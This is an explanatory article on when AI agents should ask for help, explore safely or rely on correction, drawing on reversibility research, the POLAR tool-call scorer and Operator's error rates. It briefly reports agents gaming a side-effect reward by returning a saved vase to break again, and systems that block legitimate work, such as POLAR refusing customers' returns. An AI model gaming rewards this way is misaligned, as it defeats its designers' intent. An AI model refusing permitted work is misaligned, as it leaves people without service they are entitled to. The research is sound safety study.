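The proof places the inputs on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into many equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next. Local generalisation forces the risk in a narrow section to be small, so a wrong guess usually does no harm, but the agent has to guess often.

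Suppose the agent handles a million inputs, asks 10,000 questions, and faces 100,000 sections. It never asks about at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 inputs. If *L* is 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 400,000. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/400,000), or 32%. With a trillion inputs, 100 million questions, and ten billion sections, the chance is about four in a million.

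The number of sections has to grow more slowly than the number of inputs. With one section per input, each wrong guess would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe with probability at least about e^(−*L*/2), or 61% for *L* = 1. The number of sections also has to grow faster than the number of questions, so that the agent cannot cover most sections by asking.

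### When a few answers are enough

The agent fails in that example because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in ordinary online learning. The Littlestone dimension is one measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is the number of mistakes that a hostile opponent can force on the best non-random learner when one policy in the class is always right. For the 1,000 rules above, it is at most nine. The result holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if the inputs are reasonably spread out and the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination.

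The algorithm begins with a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each the same weight. It then repeats these steps:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and looks at the action that policy recommends.
3. It checks its record of earlier answers for a sufficiently similar input on which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record.

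The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits how much risk each departure adds. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action for a nearby input, so the added risk is at most *L* times the distance. The difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the per-round differences, provided the mentor's probability is at least as high in every round. Total regret is therefore at most the number of departures times the largest risk one departure can add.

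When one number describes each input, the number of departures over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^(1/3), and the risk from each shrinks as *T*^(−2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million rounds would produce 100 departures, each adding a risk of one in 10,000, for a total of 1%. The number of questions is limited because the inputs that prompt them must mostly lie some distance apart, and a bounded space has room for only a limited number of such points.

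The guarantee is far weaker for more complicated inputs. The table applies the formulas to inputs with more dimensions, again leaving out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how quickly the guarantees improve.

| Numbers describing an input | Share of rounds with a question, 1 million rounds | Added chance of catastrophe, 1 million rounds | Share of rounds with a question, 1 trillion rounds | Added chance of catastrophe, 1 trillion rounds |
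|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 28% | 8% |
| 20 | 84% | 71% | 71% | 51% |

An email with its recipients, attachments and history takes many more than 20 numbers to describe. So although the theorem proves that safe learning is possible in principle, it doesn't provide a usable safety margin for an agent that handles email.

### Actions that change the world for good

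The model so far compares the agent's payoffs with what the mentor would have received on the same inputs. But an agent's actions also affect which situations it meets later, and a bad action can leave it in a situation the mentor would never have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut and colleagues, therefore starts the mentor and the agent from the same position and lets them act separately from then on. If the mentor reaches a good state that lasts for ever and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret grows with every round it spends in the trap.

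The proof splits this regret into two parts:

- State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's, supposing that the mentor acted in both.
- Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's would be in the situations the agent has reached.

Theories that evaluate an agent from its current state include only action-based regret, which is zero once the agent is in a trap. The follow-up limits state-based regret by applying local generalisation to the effects of actions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next states change only slightly, so the agent is unlikely to end up far from where the mentor would have gone.

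The main theorem builds on this in three stages. Plaut and colleagues start with an ordinary algorithm that receives a correction after every round and adapt it to learn from occasional answers. They then make it ask in unfamiliar states, which keeps the total chance of catastrophe low. Finally, they prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over *T* rounds, its regret is at most *T* + 1 times the bound from the second stage.

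For states described by *n* numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), so their averages per round approach zero. Average regret also approaches zero in ordinary theory, but here that means the probability of early ruin does too. If the agent fell into a trap near the start with probability *q*, and the mentor went on to earn a steady reward, the agent's expected loss would be about *q* times everything the mentor earned, so average regret could approach zero only if *q* approached zero as well.

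### What separates an answer from a correction

A mentor's answer and an after-the-fact correction can contain the same information. An agent can learn which address to use from "That list belongs to Martin in accounts" either before or after sending the email. But if the answer comes first, the agent learns a safe action without anyone having tried an unsafe one, so nothing needs repair.

A correction may also contain less information than a mentor's answer. If an agent has ten possible recipients for an email and the user only ever says "not that one", it could send nine wrong emails before it knows the right address. A mentor can tell it the right address in one answer.

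Corrections also depend on the user noticing the mistake, while answers depend on the agent recognising that it should ask, which it may fail to do when it is confidently wrong.

The follow-up's algorithm uses both kinds of feedback. In a familiar state, it occasionally asks the mentor but takes its own proposed action anyway, using the answer only to choose better in later rounds. The answer could arrive after the action, so it serves as an after-the-fact correction. In an unfamiliar state, the agent waits for the answer and obeys it. The algorithm can rely on corrections in familiar states because a mistake there adds only a small, known amount of risk. An agent that tidies folders could likewise learn from complaints about routine filing and ask before it handles a kind of document it has never seen.

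### Agents that compare possible worlds

Earlier researchers had agents decide when to ask by reasoning about possible worlds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of its environment and updates them with Bayes' rule. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. Given four models with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, the agent considers the first three. If the 8% model predicts that deleting a folder will also destroy its backup, the agent will probably leave the folder alone, but it ignores a similar prediction from the 2% model.

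A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and defers if the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent expects to do with its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before, even a disaster its designers have not thought to describe, provided the event is not too complex. However, the required calculations are infeasible in general. Plaut and colleagues criticise the comparison with the mentor because it starts from wherever the agent has ended up, and so overlooks losses along the way.

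Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy from the start. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and about an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent samples a hypothesis and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the agent goes ahead, because the advisor avoids traps and the action is therefore very probably safe. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from what happens.

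This agent can do better than its advisor because it learns from the advisor which actions are safe and from experience which of those are best. If it plans about *H* steps ahead, its total regret grows at most as *H*^(3/4) and the number of times it delegates as *H*^(1/4). However, Kosoy's regret bound for the worst hypothesis also grows as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the bound guarantees nothing until *H* is about a trillion, even ignoring its other factors.

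### When the mentor is wrong

Plaut and colleagues promise only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If each of the mentor's actions has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the mentor has about a 10% chance of causing one over 1,000 actions, and so does an agent that performs equally well. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

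A mentor who acts safely may also be unreliable at checking an agent's actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else begins it. In these models, the mentor chooses the action. A user who confirms an agent's choice has the harder job of spotting what is wrong with it, so the theorems don't directly apply to approval buttons.

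*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies agents that learn to correct an expert's answers instead of just following them. Its guarantee adds up the prediction errors the agent makes while learning those corrections, as ordinary regret does. This is reasonable if such errors are tolerable, but an agent can't safely experiment to find out whether the expert is wrong about which file to destroy.

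Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. If it changed, as the simulated users' tastes did in Liang and colleagues' work, the agent could keep reusing an outdated answer.

### When similarity misleads

The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need a perfect measure of how far an input is from earlier ones. An email to Martin in accounts and an email to Martin at the supplier may differ by only a few characters in the address, so they would be nearly identical under a naive measure. Local generalisation can still hold if inputs are described so that the two emails are far apart, but the agent then needs to measure distance using that description.

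In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent can tell when to ask for help. They trained an agent on a video game in which it runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. They then moved the coin to random places and let the agent ask an expert, another agent trained on the new levels.

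Asking for help always improved the results across 1,000 levels. But when the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in an unexpected place. An agent that asked at random times did better because it got some of its help earlier. Asking in response to unusual images or internal states worked only about as well as asking at random.

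Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible by training a separate system on the new levels to decide when to ask. It greatly outperformed every other method. One version, which used the raw image, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The original agent's internal state seems not to have represented the coin, presumably because running right had always been enough to succeed, so a distance based on that state could not have revealed that anything was wrong.

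The experiment used one simple game and one training method, and modern language models represent far more of what they see. It still shows how asking first can turn into after-the-fact correction, when the agent asks only after its mistake has produced a surprising result. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for this problem, in which agents never interact with an expert during training but must decide when to hand over control in changed environments.

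### When nobody is there to ask

An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1, but its reward can be arbitrarily negative. The reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between inputs. The policy is known to work on one central, familiar input.

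Liaw and Plaut proved that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very strange inputs are common enough. They also proved that caution has limits. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can do well, because each time acting might be disastrous and abstaining might waste an opportunity.

Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of ln *T* around the familiar input and abstains on inputs clearly outside it. It divides the inside into small cubes and acts in each until the results show that acting there is harmful. With *T* = 1 million rounds and *L* = 1, the boundary is about 14 units away, so one bad action can cancel the reward from about 14 of the best actions. Average regret goes to zero as *T* grows if the inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

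This agent learns from its own mistakes, but only where the harm they can cause has a limit. It is therefore the closest of these models to an agent that relies on after-the-fact correction. It also shows that such an agent would need a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic lacks, and advance knowledge of how quickly danger can increase with unfamiliarity. An agent also learns nothing about an action by abstaining from it, so the region outside the boundary stays unexplored.

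In this model, how large a loss is acceptable depends on the number of rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any loss, however large, becomes negligible over enough rounds, but averaging does not reduce the loss for the user who suffers it.

### Losses that are serious but not final

In the model with a mentor, catastrophe is all or nothing, but many real losses are partial. Plaut and colleagues also prove a version in which regret is a sum, which they interpret as the total irreversible damage, and the same algorithm keeps this sum small. A designer could therefore apply the theory to both an evening's lost work and a destroyed archive, provided the lost work is given less weight.

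The agent in that theory still learns nothing from the damage itself. Plaut and colleagues note that their model does not capture cases such as someone becoming more careful about food after serious but not fatal food poisoning. For agents that handle files, the model leaves out a lot of useful evidence, since the developers whom Tang and colleagues studied complained far more often about damage that was easy to reverse than about damage that was hard to reverse.

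Evidence from recoverable mistakes helps prevent permanent losses only if the agent can tell which of those mistakes resemble irreversible ones. Liaw and Plaut's agent applies each result only to the small cube of inputs where it occurred. It also never moves its boundary outwards, even if everything near the edge turns out to be safe. Liaw and Plaut suggest relaxing both limits as future improvements. An agent that did extend its boundary would have to judge each time whether a mistake at the next step would still be recoverable.

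## How an agent can explore and keep a way back

One way to test whether a mistake is still recoverable is to check if the agent could get back to where it started. Safe exploration researchers have studied this test for years, mostly with simulated robots. Their reinforcement learning agents have to try unfamiliar actions, so the researchers try to limit them to actions they can come back from.

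In this research, "irreversible" usually describes a state that the agent cannot leave on its own. For example, a robot arm bolted to a table cannot retrieve a mug it has knocked to the floor, although a person could pick it up. The damage from entering such a state can often be compensated for.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room of six squares, one of which is a pit:

| Top left | Top middle | Top right |
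|---|---|---|
| Start | Pit | Goal |

The robot can step to any neighbouring square, but not diagonally. It can drop into the pit but not climb out. The robot could cross in two steps if the bottom middle square were ordinary floor, but going round by the top takes four. At first the robot doesn't know the pit is there.

### A way home with high probability

Most early exploration methods assumed that an agent could always get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most physical systems would break long before they had explored much. They replaced the assumption with a requirement. Suppose someone recalls the agent at an unpredictable time *T*. The agent's policy is δ-safe if

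P(the agent gets home after a recall at time *T*) ≥ δ

This probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. The agent then chooses the δ-safe policy it expects to learn the most from.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the bottom middle square is a pit. If it is recalled just after it steps there, it has a 90% chance of getting home. If the required chance, δ, is 95%, it has to go round by the top, but if δ is 85%, it may take the short cut. The agent also needs a single return plan that it can follow without knowing which of its guesses is right. If one of two paths leads home and the other into a trap, a way back certainly exists, but an agent that can't tell them apart has only an even chance of finding it.

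Checking the requirement exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a cautious estimate of the chance of return. They tested it on a simulated rover with real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

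| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, the one with the loosest requirement learned the most, but few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing a real rover.

The estimate can also be too cautious. On one small test map, it put the chance of getting stuck at twice the true value, so the agent would reject some trips that met the requirement. A simpler method, which planned with the average of all the possible maps, was not cautious enough. It did as badly as having no requirement, even with δ at 98%.

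The rover's state was its position, so it could have crushed some equipment, driven home and still satisfied the requirement. An agent that handles files has the same problem if the test covers only the folder it works in, because it can send an email and leave the folder unchanged.

### A reset policy with a veto

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent calculates its way home from a model of its surroundings. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the agent learn to get back by practice. It trains one policy to do the task and another to restore the starting state. Before the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, it estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the reset policy could expect afterwards. The action goes ahead only if

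*Q*(*s*, *a*) > *Q*min

Otherwise the reset policy takes over. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, *Q* is the estimated chance of getting back.

In the six-square room, the robot's first estimate for the pit is a guess. If the guess is 0.6 and *Q*min is 0.4, the robot steps in. Its attempts to return all fail, and a person has to lift it out. The estimate falls towards zero, and the reset policy blocks the step from then on.

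Eysenbach and colleagues counted these rescues, which they call hard resets. In a small grid with traps, raising *Q*min from 0 to 0.4 reduced them by 78% without making the agent take longer to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many rescues as one trained in the ordinary way, and eventually did equally well. A simulated runner that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ran better in the end, because it spent less of its training stuck.

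A veto that is too strict stops the agent from learning. The system keeps several estimates of *Q* because any one may be wrong, and a pessimistic version blocks an action if any estimate is below the threshold *Q*min. In the grid, this version failed to solve the task when *Q*min was high. The method also treats every rescue as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

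### Which state came first

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility without labels from people. A neural network receives pairs of observations from recorded runs, in shuffled order, and learns to predict which came first. If one always precedes the other, the step between them is probably irreversible. For example, the order of frames is easy to tell in a film of a glass falling and shattering, but hard to tell in a film of a bouncing ball.

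For a step from state *s* to state *s*′, the estimate is in effect

*p* = (pairs in which *s*′ came before *s*) / (all pairs containing both)

For the glass, *p* is 0, and for the ball it is about 0.5. The agent treats a step as irreversible if *p* is below a threshold. It can then refuse the step and choose again, or take the step and accept a fixed deduction from its reward. In the six-square room, the robot never visits the pit before the start, so *p* is 0 for stepping into the pit. For moving to the top left, *p* is close to 0.5 if the robot wanders back and forth.

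*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a task in which an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps. Standard agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000. An agent that chose its moves at random, but rejected those with *p* below 0.4, lasted all 50,000. To do this from its first step, it needed an estimator already trained on recorded runs, presumably including some in which the pole fell.

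The order of events also depends on the agent's habits. If an agent often opens drawers and never closes them, its records will always show the drawer closed first, and opening a drawer will look irreversible. Repairs by people can cause the opposite mistake. If the record continues while someone lifts the robot out of the pit and puts it back at the start, the pit will look like a place the robot can leave on its own. Similarly, deleting files could look reversible to a software agent if a user restored them and the log did not show who had done it.

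*Learning to Undo* (2025) has since combined a reversibility estimate of this kind with rollback.

### A price on lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how many possible futures an action closes off. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the largest achievable average of γ^*N*

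where *N* is the number of steps needed to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, *R* is simply the best chance of ever getting there. They then compare the agent's actual state *s* with the state *b* that would have resulted if it had done nothing on its last move:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = average over all states *z* of max(*R*(*b*; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0)

The agent's reward for the move becomes *r* − β·*d*, where β sets the price of lost possibilities.

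The robot can reach all six squares before it steps into the pit, and only one afterwards. With γ = 1, stepping into the pit therefore has *d* = 5/6, while stepping to the top left has *d* = 0. If β is 3, the robot will enter the pit only for a reward above 2.5.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several versions in small grid worlds and found that the choice of comparison strongly affected what the agent did. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer. An agent that compared the present with the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it could not be undone. In another world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. Some agents that compared the present with a world in which they had never acted took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each move with doing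 nothing on that move prevented both behaviours.

A third world tested whether the agent could distinguish worse losses from lesser ones. The agent could push a box aside, or take a shorter route that pushed the box permanently into a corner. A penalty based only on whether the previous state was still reachable scored 0 out of 1, because either push made that state unreachable. Relative reachability scored close to 1.

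But the measure can badly underestimate large losses. Suppose an agent could break any of the 100 vases in a room. Breaking one puts half of all the combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 when γ is 1. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking all 100 brings the total to almost exactly 1. The last 99 vases together add no more to the penalty than the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, which could help.

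Computing reachability between all pairs of states is also impractical outside small grids, and doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. An agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling the coffee, because the coffee would have spilled anyway.

### Asking people where the way back ended

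Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, added people's judgements to this line of work. Their system, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent could still recover from its present state. Training goes round in a loop:

1. The agent practises until the classifier puts that probability below 0.5.
2. It may then act at random for a fixed number of steps, to collect more examples of what being stuck looks like, before it asks for help.
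3. A person returns everything to the start and labels the states visited since the last rescue as recoverable or not.
4. The classifier learns from the labels, and the agent starts again.

The labels also change the agent's rewards. In a trap, every step earns slightly less than the worst reward available elsewhere. Because the agent stays in the trap, the total value of entering it is

(*R*min − ε)/(1 − γ)

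where *R*min is the worst ordinary reward, ε is the extra penalty and γ discounts later rewards. If *R*min is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, that value is −10. Any action that keeps the agent out of traps is worth more.

The reset and the labels correspond to the repair and the lesson in a user correction. Both come after the mistake, but the labels are more specific than an ordinary complaint because the person identifies when the agent could no longer fix the problem by itself. If an agent had deleted a file, for example, the user might point to the moment it emptied the trash.

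The person needs to judge only a few states in each run. An agent can't leave a trap, so every state after a trapped one is also trapped, and every state before a recoverable one is also recoverable. The system can therefore find where the agent became trapped by repeatedly halving the part of the run left to search. In a run of 1,000 states, the person first judges state 500, then state 750 if the agent could still recover at 500, or state 250 if it could not. About ten judgments are enough to label all 1,000 states.

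Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Labels needed | Rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze with trenches | 3,260 | On a fixed schedule, every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug on a table | 1,021 | 80 |
| Putting a peg in a hole | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed without flipping over | 8,748 | About 750 |

In the maze, 3,260 answers labelled 200,000 states. A version that asked for a label only when the classifier was unsure needed fewer than 100 labels and succeeded about as often. The mug and peg agents trained for about 3 million steps, and their requests for help levelled off as they learned. Both needed far fewer rescues than agents using the methods from *Leave no Trace* and *There Is No Turning Back*.

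The table leaves out some of the help the agents received. The mug agent started with 1,000 examples of trap states as well as demonstrations of the task. The simulator supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how well people would label states. Xie and colleagues tested wrong labels in the maze, using a majority vote over ten neighbouring states to reduce their effect. When trenches had a 20% chance of being labelled safe, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. When safe ground near the trenches had a 20% chance of being labelled a trap, it succeeded about 80% of the time.

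The classifier can also fail to recognise a trap that first appears late in training, and the agent then continues without asking for help. The random steps the agent takes after a suspected accident are also a problem outside a simulator. They made learning noticeably more efficient in the maze, and they do little harm when a mug is already on the floor. But an agent that suspects it has just sent confidential data to a stranger should not take random actions in the same inbox.

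### Scoring a tool call before it runs

A robot has to discover what it can undo, but people can often look up what a software tool does. The tool classes of Waghmare and Sufi and the reversibility ratio of Zhai and colleagues both use such knowledge. *POLAR*, published in October 2026, uses it to score each tool call before the call runs. A person first writes an ontology, a structured list of how each tool's effects can be undone. The system then uses this list and the current records to look for a sequence of undo steps, and scores each step.

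| What the ontology records about the tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* |
| The same tool can undo it while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it at a loss | *w*·(1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It affects something outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the person's confidence in the entry, from just above 0 to 1. A sequence's score is its weakest step's score. The system blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose *w* is 0.9 for changing a flight booking. If changing the booking back loses 10% of its value, the score is 0.81 and the call goes through. If it loses 20%, the score is 0.72 and the system blocks the call.

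*POLAR* reports tests with six language models on simulated customer service in three industries, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table shows how a model's average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when the model ran with the system.

| Industry | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
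| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

Average reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. The four clear gains were all in airline tasks, with models that had done poorly on those tasks without the system. The two strongest models did worse with the system in both airline and retail tasks. Many of the blocked retail calls were returns and exchanges of delivered goods. The ontology scores these calls zero because they affect something outside the system, but a customer who asks to return shoes usually wants the return to go through.

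Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, one of the four models that had gained, the researchers removed every ontology entry except exact inverses. The airline ontology has none, so the system blocked nearly every change. The average reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from changing bookings. The tests also measured only completed tasks, so they can't show how many irreversible mistakes the system prevented.

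### Learning about traps without falling into them

One objection to these methods is that an agent may have to fall into some traps to learn where they are. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. PAINT's mug agent needed 80 rescues, which is acceptable in simulation but would not be if each failure destroyed something irreplaceable.

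If similar states carry similar risks, an agent can learn about a trap from the safe states around it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested this idea on simulated Martian terrain. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby measurements and becomes less certain farther from them. The rover moved only where the method predicted with high confidence that the ground was safe and that the rover could get back. It explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and never entered the crater, but it left some safe ground near the crater unexplored. Like the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, the method assumes that similar states carry similar risks, which is more reliable for slopes than for email addresses.

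An agent can also learn about traps without causing any permanent loss. It can practise deleting files on disposable copies, or study recordings of other agents' accidents. The estimator in *There Is No Turning Back* can train on existing recordings. People can also warn the agent about dangers, either by giving it an ontology or by acting as its mentor. These methods don't help when an action is unlike anything the agent knows and nobody can explain it. Kosoy's example of the two worlds with swapped traps still applies in that case, and the agent can only avoid the action or take the risk.

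### Permanent acts that are right

The opposite objection is that these methods would forbid useful but irreversible acts, such as sending a letter. This is a fair criticism of the stricter methods. PAINT assumes that the best policy never leaves the states from which the agent can return. If "home" includes what the recipient knows, the agent cannot return home after posting a letter, so even a modest value of δ would rule it out.

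Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by penalizing irreversible actions instead of banning them. In their example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty for the eggs. The few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Ferret reports evidence that this can work in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. About half the levels require at least one irreversible push. An agent penalized for such pushes got stuck less often than one that wasn't, and still solved nearly all the levels.

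Penalizing permanent actions requires someone to decide how large each penalty should be. Suppose sending a letter is worth 10 points to the agent and the penalty for its permanence is 4. The agent will send it. If it has confused the addresses of two people named Martin, it will send the letter to the wrong one just as readily, because the letter is equally permanent either way. The agent can use reversibility to judge how much a mistake would matter, but not whether it is making one. For that, it has to check the address or ask the user before posting the letter.

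## Asking first, waiting, or correcting afterwards

An agent that is about to post a letter can ask its user to check the address, hold the letter back for a while, or post it and rely on the user to object later. Asking takes some of the user's attention every time, while relying on correction takes it only when the agent has made a mistake, but a letter that has been posted can't be called back.

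### The break-even point

A simple comparison needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if it is wrong
- *d*, the chance that someone notices the error in time
- *f*, the share of the loss that a correction then recovers
- *q*, the chance that a confirmation catches the error
- *c*, the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time

If the agent acts without asking, correction recovers an average share *d* × *f* of the loss. The expected loss is

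*p* × *L* × (1 − *d* × *f*)

If the agent asks first, the user pays *c* and stops a share *q* of the errors. The other errors go ahead, and later correction can still repair some of the damage, so the expected cost is

*c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* × (1 − *d* × *f*)

Asking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *q* × *L* × (1 − *d* × *f*) > *c*

Suppose an agent is clearing out old files, and the user wants to keep 5% of the files it picks. Losing one of those costs $50, asking first catches 80% of the errors, and each question takes $0.25 of the user's time. If the agent moves files to the trash and *d* × *f* is 0.95, asking saves an average of $0.10 per file, which is less than it costs, so the agent should act without asking. If the agent deletes files permanently, *d* × *f* is 0 and asking saves an average of $2.00 per file, so it should ask.

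The two sides are equal when *d* × *f* is 0.875. A trash folder alone doesn't guarantee that *d* × *f* is that high, because the user also has to notice the mistake. If there is a 50% chance that the user notices the file is gone before the trash empties, asking saves $1.00, even though the trash holds a perfect copy.

The formula also leaves out the effort of making the correction. If the user values that effort at *e* dollars, the left side becomes *p* × *q* × (*L* × (1 − *d* × *f*) + *d* × *e*). With *d* at 0.95 and *f* at 1, the agent should ask even before moving a file to the trash if the user values the effort of restoring it at more than about $4.

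### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent can also leave the file alone. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, included this option in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that used the email a user was reading to estimate the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that chance and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut started on the appointment, asked the user, or did nothing.

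A simplified version of his analysis gives two thresholds. Let *w* be the chance that the user wants the action, *b* its value if so, and *h* the loss that remains after any correction if not. Assume that the user always answers correctly. Asking is better than doing nothing when *w* is above *c*/*b*, and acting is better than asking when *w* is above 1 − *c*/*h*. If clearing out an unwanted file is worth $2, the earlier figures give these ranges:

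| | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the trash (*h* = $2.50) | Below 12.5% | 12.5% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Delete permanently (*h* = $50) | Below 12.5% | 12.5% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |

An agent that is 95% sure should therefore use the trash without asking, but ask before a permanent deletion. These thresholds work only if the agent's confidence is accurate.

Horvitz also considered when to interrupt. LookOut gave people time to read an email before it offered help, and waited longer for longer emails. Timing matters even more for an agent that works for hours, because a question asked at midnight may hold up its work until morning, even if the user could answer it in ten seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for approval. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, a model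 it released in September 2026, may stop to ask a question when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

### How often agents ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports an early test of how often an agent's mistakes are hard to undo. Operator used a web browser as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

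- Operator sent an email to the wrong person.
- In two cases, it wrongly removed labels from a large number of emails.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

With so few errors, the true rate of serious ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11% of such tasks. The five also differ in how long a correction would have helped. The email probably could not be recalled after a few minutes, but the reminder did no harm until the user missed a dose, so anyone who checked the calendar before then could have fixed it completely.

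OpenAI's main remedy was to make Operator ask for confirmation before final steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

These two figures are consistent only if users catch nearly every error when asked. If an agent asks in a share *a* of the cases that need it, and users catch a share *q* of the errors in those cases, confirmations prevent a share *a* × *q* of the errors. With *a* at 0.92, a 90% reduction requires *q* to be about 0.98. If *q* were 0.8, the reduction would be about 74%. This is only a rough check, because the two tests used different tasks.

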